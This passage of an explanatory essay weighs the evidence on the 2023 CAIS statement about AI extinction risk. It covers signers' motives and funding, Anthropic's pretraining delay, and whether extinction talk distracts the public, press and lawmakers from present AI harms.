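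Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from American tax filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as CAIS's second-largest funder, at $2.5 million. That foundation manages money for many separate donors, so its name doesn't reveal who made the gift. The filings cover grants from other nonprofits and would not show a direct donation from a company. Kantrowitz was right to ask, and the public record doesn't fully answer his question. It shows a charity paying for work on a danger it already cared about, with no sign that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic paid for the campaign. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave CAIS an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough to run for about another year.

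### What can a motive show?

Even if every chief executive on the list signed purely for profit, the danger would be just as large. A burglar alarm salesman has a motive for telling you about burglaries in your street, but you would check whether they happened by asking the neighbours or the police.

A signer's motive affects how much you can learn from the warning. A warning is stronger evidence when the person is much more likely to give it if it is true than if it is false. An executive might sign with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it were not. That signature would barely raise the odds that the danger is real, multiplying them by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A professor with less to gain might sign with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, which would multiply the odds by three. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the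 real probabilities.

The figures are only illustrations, and they overstate how much evidence real signatures provide, because colleagues persuade one another. Still, distrust of Altman is a reason to ignore his signature, not to believe the opposite of what he signed, and it gives readers little reason to discount the professor's signature.

Motive also matters when the person giving the warning proposes a remedy. Someone can accept an executive's warning and still examine who would benefit from the licensing the executive recommends.

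Schneier had no AI company to promote, so marketing doesn't explain his signature. By his own account he put AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". When he signed, he was thinking of a talk he had given that April about humanity's power outgrowing its systems of government. He ended his post by saying he should learn not to sign group statements. In the October essay, less than five months after signing, he and Sanders called the doomsayers' "hype about hypothetical existential risks" a misguided bet. His case does lend some support to the accusation of exaggeration, since he signed without believing that AI threatened extinction.

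The people who build a dangerous technology may also understand it best. Goudarzi had asked why AI developers would "release, and continue to improve" something they feared so much. Mike Laws of Columbia Journalism Review reminded her editor, John Mecklin, that veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had founded the Bulletin itself in 1945, and asked whether the AI developers were any different. Mecklin replied that he didn't see the "discontinuity" Laws saw, that Goudarzi had only reported what some observers wondered, and that the Bulletin had always published conflicting views. He didn't say whether the comparison was apt. It fits Hinton, who had left the industry, better than Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who were still competing to build the next model.

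Amodei (2026) later gave one answer to Goudarzi's question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would get it first. This answer may be right, but it also lets Anthropic stay in business, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the burglar-alarm salesman's.

### What did the warnings cost?

Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and what people give up is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. He wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt," and added that executives toned down their fears for the press and expressed them more freely in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect executives to express more fear in public than in private. Samuel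 Marks, who was still at Anthropic, supported him, writing that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

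Sceptics remained unconvinced. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026) made a similar case in Fortune the following month, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Marx and Serazio could be right about the effect of such warnings even if Coxon was right about the intention behind them.

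On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

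Some forecasters thought this fell far short of what was needed. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but wanted AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible. Anthropic had also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

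A six-week delay could hurt Anthropic in a close race, which counts against the idea that its warnings are only talk. But if Lifland is right that safety would take years, six weeks would do very little to protect anyone. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Sceptics may cite that rise, but Amodei announced several measures at once, and one morning's trading can't show which of them investors liked.

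## Did talk of extinction distract from harms AI was already doing?

Within two days, several critics accused the statement of drawing attention away from more urgent problems, and some thought its backers intended this. Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that companies like OpenAI wanted to "move public attention away from" their use of data without consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. She also objected to the comparison with pandemics and climate change, although the statement doesn't mention climate change. She said both were already hurting millions of people, while the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical". Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter.

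Elizabeth Renieris told the BBC that she worried more about unfair automated decisions that nobody can understand or contest, and about misinformation "fracturing reality". She added that companies training AI on other people's writing, art and music had moved "tremendous wealth and power" out of public hands. In tweets that Salon quoted, Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, predicted that "you'll never see these people signing a document like this" about harm that companies such as OpenAI were already causing.

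The Distributed AI Research Institute recirculated its March reply to the pause letter. According to Popular Science, the institute blamed AI's harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Emily Bender also said that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, as did Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023).

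The charge won more prominent supporters in June. Timnit Gebru, the institute's founder, called extinction talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI, according to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* then ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

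Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied that people could work on both present and future risks. He told the BBC that the two "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because fixing some of today's problems would help with later ones. He also said it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to address only them.

The distraction charge is true only if attention is limited and extinction talk draws it away from present harms. In a Noema essay that summer, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that people have finite attention and copy one another in choosing what to attend to. That supports only the first condition. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about biased software, but it might equally drop a phone review or a story about Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The answer may also differ between the public, the press and lawmakers.

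### The public

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large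 their impact would be.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
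| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction charge. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few striking results would probably turn up by chance. But the June participants were all American, so the experiment can't rule out a real effect among the British. The paper's title is a little too firm. The wording in its results section, no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is a fairer summary.

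Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which suggests that many weren't thinking of everyone dying when they considered existential harms.

Survey questions also remind people of the subject, so someone who has forgotten about biased hiring software will remember it when asked to rate it. Although the experiments show that extinction headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, they therefore don't show that people keep thinking about those harms unprompted. Emma Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

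Google searches come closer to measuring what people think about unprompted. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" both rose after extinction risk became major news in spring 2023, but interest in AI was growing generally, which could have masked a drop caused by extinction talk. In a simple statistical model that accounts for this growth, more searching about extinction risk was associated with slightly less searching for "AI ethics" and somewhat less for "copyright", but more for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, so it's weak evidence either way.

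Bender and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. Talk of extinction seems to have helped its critics find an audience, although people who follow an argument about whether such talk is a distraction aren't necessarily learning about biased software.

### What people thought of the statement

On June 2 and 3, 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It did not ask what should receive less attention in return, so respondents could agree without giving up another priority. They were also not especially frightened. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 68% worried about AI's negative effects in daily life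 "only a little bit" at most.

Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about worry in April. It estimated that a random American in June would be more worried than a random American in April 52% of the time, counting ties as half. No change would give 50%, so worry rose very slightly, if at all. This is some evidence against a sudden panic, but it can't settle the distraction charge, because the question covered all of AI's negative effects together. If people had begun to worry more about extinction and less about misinformation, their overall worry might have stayed the same.

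A follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Luccioni had similarly compared AI extinction risk with more concrete dangers. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. The main themes did not include the charge that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, though one respondent feared governments using AI "on their own people" more than a rogue machine.

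Later polls using the statement's wording gave very different results, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, agreement among 89 people rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, gave the talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he also co-wrote. His audience had chosen to come, so the 93% is weak evidence of what the public thought. The polls sampled such different groups that they don't show whether agreement changed over time.

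Warning of extinction may not be the most effective way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

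None of this research can show what editors or legislators do. Survey participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, but an editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings, so they have to choose which dangers to prioritize even if their readers and voters don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

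### The press

Extinction made several British front pages on May 31, 2023, but it was a small part of reporting on AI's dangers over a longer period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described some negative effect of AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024. The AI model GPT-4o sorted the effects into categories, and one article could fall into several.

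About half the articles (50.6%) covered what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception. Another 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of articles, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias alone. Europe had one of the highest shares for existential risks among the six regions, at only 9.0%. The share was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Societal risks were the most common category in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa.

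The environment got much less coverage, appearing in only 1.9% of articles. Luccioni tweeted charts of Google's rising emissions in the week of the statement, and the press does seem to have paid little attention to her subject. But the figures don't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of the environment.

The sample left out Latin America and most paywalled articles, and the researchers judged that GPT-4o put about 15% of a test set into plainly wrong categories. These flaws are probably too small to explain a gap as wide as 50.6% to 7.2%. The figures also combine the months before and after the statement, which is a bigger problem for testing the distraction charge. They show that extinction didn't dominate the news, but not whether there would have been more stories about bias without the talk of extinction.

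### Lawmakers and funders

The clearest sign of distraction came at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the emphasis unsurprising, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. That defence is only partly convincing, because companies also sell biased software across borders.

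There was much less sign of distraction in Washington. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts money and "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, although introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is evidence that policymakers noticed these harms in 2023, but not of lasting protection.

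In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill could hold back innovation and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems. Swoboda and colleagues take these decisions as evidence that politicians had not lost sight of present harms. Although legislators spent months on the vetoed bill, they passed the deepfake bills in the same session, so one effort evidently didn't prevent the other. Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk the following year.

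Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. The Distributed AI Research Institute received $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years in its previous Ford grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the statement. The increases rule out an immediate collapse in funding but not a slower shift, and they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

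### Is there a trade-off?

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, lay out the distraction charge as a formal argument. The first premise is that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

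The researchers find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise than fear of extinction. Executives have long influenced policy debates, and in industries such as tobacco they used that influence to play danger down. On the second premise, the researchers note that attention is not always fixed, so concern about one risk can increase concern about another. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported".

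The analysis is useful, but it makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be. Luccioni's complaint requires only that companies steer the conversation, and could be right even if the other three effects didn't exist. The researchers also concede that there may be some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction. One of the paper's lead authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Critics who distrust the companies' motives will want to know this, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

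Nature's editorial drew a sharper reply from Price and Connelly (2023). In *Nature and the Machines*, they said the journal "absurdly" assumed that people can't worry about two things at once. Both had led a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they were defending their own field. They pointed out that the two kinds of danger are sometimes connected. For instance, if addictive algorithms damage people's mental health, society will find every other threat harder to handle.

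Huw Price, a philosopher, developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The title is his slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, so anyone who sets that danger aside needs to be very sure they are right. Price thought Nature's editors could not have been sure enough to dismiss the warnings as "fearmongering". He said leading scientists were giving probabilities for AI that were far from tiny, in answer to the objection that his rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

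Price's rule is a good reason not to ignore extinction risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get or whose budget should pay for it. He accepted that time and money are limited and recommended that the same community work on both kinds of risk. In August 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan likewise argued in Time that the problems have common causes and leave "much room for collaboration", though they admitted that the work sometimes differs. A regulator with the power to inspect AI models could check whether they discriminate and whether they help people make weapons, but it would need different tests for each and people to run them.
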